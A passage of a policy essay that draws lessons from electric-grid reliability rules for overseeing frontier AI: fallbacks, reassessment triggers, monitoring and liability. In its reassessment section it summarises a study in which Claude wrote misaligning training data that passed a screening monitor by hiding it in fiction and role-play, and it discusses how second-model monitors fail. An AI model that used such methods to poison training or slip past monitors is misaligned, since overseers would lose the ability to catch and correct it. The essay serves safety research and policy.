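Some AI agents' jobs have an equally good fallback. Dai and colleagues describe an agent that orders stock for a warehouse. If its orders begin to swing too widely, a fixed rule takes over and restocks to a set level. With a level of 100 units, 60 in stock and 15 on the way, the rule orders 25. The rule may waste some money, but a manager can check it in a minute. If the trouble continues, a person has to authorise each order.

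No rule that simple can replace a general-purpose model, because the model has thousands of uses. A developer's usual fallback is the previous version, which is no simpler than the new one and may share its faults. Switching back can also take time, since OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

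The organisation that uses the model is better placed to prepare a fallback, because it knows what the job requires. A hospital can return to its old triage rules, and a utility can keep a second forecast. Either could test its fallback by switching the AI off for a day, as long as its staff still know how to work without it. An approver could require a tested fallback for each important use instead of having to find one for the whole model.

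The first of two grid lessons that complicate the plan is about timing. An agent has to hand over control before it does something irreversible, just as a rover has to brake while it still has room to stop. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records could leave both the old and the new database unusable. Its owner should require it to save a complete copy of the records before it starts, or to pause for authorisation before it deletes anything.

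The other problem is scale, because if a developer withdraws a faulty model, every business that depends on it has to switch to its fallback at once. A single company might manage by calling in extra staff for a day, but 10,000 companies would be competing for the same people. Someone would have to study the effects in advance, as with many plants switching to their fallback controllers together, and no existing rule clearly gives anyone that job.

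### When to assess a model again

Triggers for reassessment work on a grid when they refer to changes an engineer can measure, such as a new droop setting or a different response to a voltage dip, though regions define these triggers differently. The rules for frontier models mostly leave the developer to decide which changes are "material" or "substantial".

The closest equivalent for frontier AI would be to run a fixed set of tests on each new version and require a full assessment if its scores differ by a set amount from those of the last fully assessed version. This suits abilities such as hacking, which tests can score, better than honesty and obedience, which a model might display more reliably when it suspects a test. A deadline for the next full assessment would still be useful as a backstop.

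Changes in what a model is allowed to do are easier to define. Connecting an unchanged chatbot to a bank account creates new risks, just as an unchanged voltage controller can become dangerous when the grid around it weakens. A rule could require a new assessment whenever a developer or customer gives a model a listed permission, such as making payments, running programs or changing its own instructions, and applying the rule would not require looking inside the model.

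Developers might prefer a third kind of trigger, based on the training data. An update could go ahead without a full assessment if a screening program found nothing worrying in its training data. This resembles NERC's treatment of routine anti-malware updates. It would save a lot of work for a company that retrains a model every few hours.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, give a reason to distrust it. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of examples, such as insecure computer code, could make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Some data had this effect even though each example looked harmless. Balcells Obeso and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's models, wanted to know whether an AI could find such data deliberately:

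1. They told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model, so that it no longer behaved as intended.
2. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those that screen Anthropic's real training data.
3. Claude had access to the monitor and could practise against it.
4. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

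The researchers deliberately made the experiment one-sided. Screening is only one of Anthropic's defences, nobody deployed the resulting models, and a normal update does not involve an opponent who has studied the monitor. The experiment therefore can't show how often screening would miss problems in ordinary data. But it does show that a model can be misaligned even when its data passes screening, so passing should not exempt an update from tests of the model itself.

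When a controller has only a few gains, an engineer can read the new values after an update and calculate their effect on a given grid, whatever data they came from. An engineer can't read a frontier model's data or its billions of changed weights in that way. Anthropic also lists the risk that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, which counts against triggers based only on the amount of computing power.

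### Monitoring an agent with another model

Grid operators monitor a plant with meters that don't depend on its controller. The meters record voltage and power even when the controller is working badly, and the operator can compare the recordings with the dynamic model's predictions.

Developers can count some AI agent events in the same way, including payments, deleted files, failed logins and requests blocked by a limit. Dai and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to respond to each signal. A single serious breach would narrow what the agent may do, repeated breaches would hand control to the fallback, and a lasting problem would bring in a person. They also want each response logged, with the reason for it. Relays, alarms and operators divide the work on a grid in a similar way.

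Developers can't detect a hidden flaw in code or a misleading email by counting, so they commonly use another language model to review the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Dai and colleagues consider this a weak safeguard in hospitals, because the second model often has the same data and blind spots as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. Only 1 percent get past both if their mistakes are independent, but the full 10 percent do if both monitors miss the same actions.

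The number of alarms is a problem too. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 84 hours of work a day. The company could raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but it would then miss more harmful actions. If it let the monitor block actions automatically, about 1,000 legitimate ones would fail every day.

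Monitoring may also be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used tests of unreleased models at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, to track the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Unlike a grid operator, who can expect a good meter to work as well on next year's inverter, a developer can't assume that a monitor will work as well on next year's model.

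That matters because the other criteria depend on monitoring. If tests of a frontier model before release are less reliable than tests of an inverter, an approver has to learn more from what happens after release. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Grids have all three, and when the plant models were wrong at Odessa, engineers could still use recordings from the plants to work out what had happened.

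### Who answers for a failure

Every large power plant in North America has a registered owner who must comply with NERC's standards. Draft bills for mandatory standards existed by 1998, but Congress passed a law only in 2005, after the blackout of August 2003 (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*).

Frontier models have known developers, and California's law already places duties on them. But several companies may share responsibility for one failure, because one trains the model, another hosts it, a third builds a product on it and a fourth uses the product. The CEPA essay cites the CrowdStrike outage, after which Delta Air Lines faced investigations and lawsuits over cancelled flights. Covino expected CrowdStrike to escape legal liability. A grid-style register would list the developer as responsible for faults in the model and the user as responsible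 for faults in its permissions and fallback.

Data centres may get such a register before the models they house. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to propose reliability standards for large computing loads by the end of the year, along with criteria for deciding which of their owners must register, according to *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026). Because these rules would cover data centres as users of electricity, an owner might have to answer for disconnecting 500 megawatts without warning, but the rules would not cover what the models inside were doing. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) contrasts utilities, which work under public oversight and formal rules, with large data centre operators, who "iterate privately, globally, and at will".

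The advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of AI models on the basis of "unspecified criteria". A grid operator can also refuse a plant, but the owner can read the requirements beforehand and find out which one the plant failed.

A standards body could supply published criteria. Under Google's proposal, an industry-funded organisation with federal oversight would set national standards and verify that the most advanced models met them before release. According to Lawfare, the idea spread quickly in 2026, from an article in April to a proposal under White House review in July. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that most versions use FINRA as their template, including the one Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July.

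Outside reviewers currently work on terms that developers have agreed to. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR, an independent evaluator. The review relied solely on that report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, describes a six-week assessment inside OpenAI that was due to start in early December. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

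These reviews give outsiders more information. But a transmission planner can reject a plant's model and make the owner revise or defend it, and neither set of published terms gives AI reviewers a comparable power. If an AI reviewer finds a serious gap, the reviewer can publish the finding only if the developer allows it, and the developer can still release the AI model.

Copying NERC would not guarantee independence either. The CEPA essay acknowledges that safety advocates would worry about lax standards and an industry policing itself, and it calls for strong government oversight in response. It also notes that the grid's self-regulation developed over decades. For much of that time, the members were regulated monopolies that could recover the cost of reliability from their customers and gained little from connecting a new plant a month before a neighbour did. AI developers compete to release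 models first, so a standards body they funded would face pressure to approve new versions quickly.
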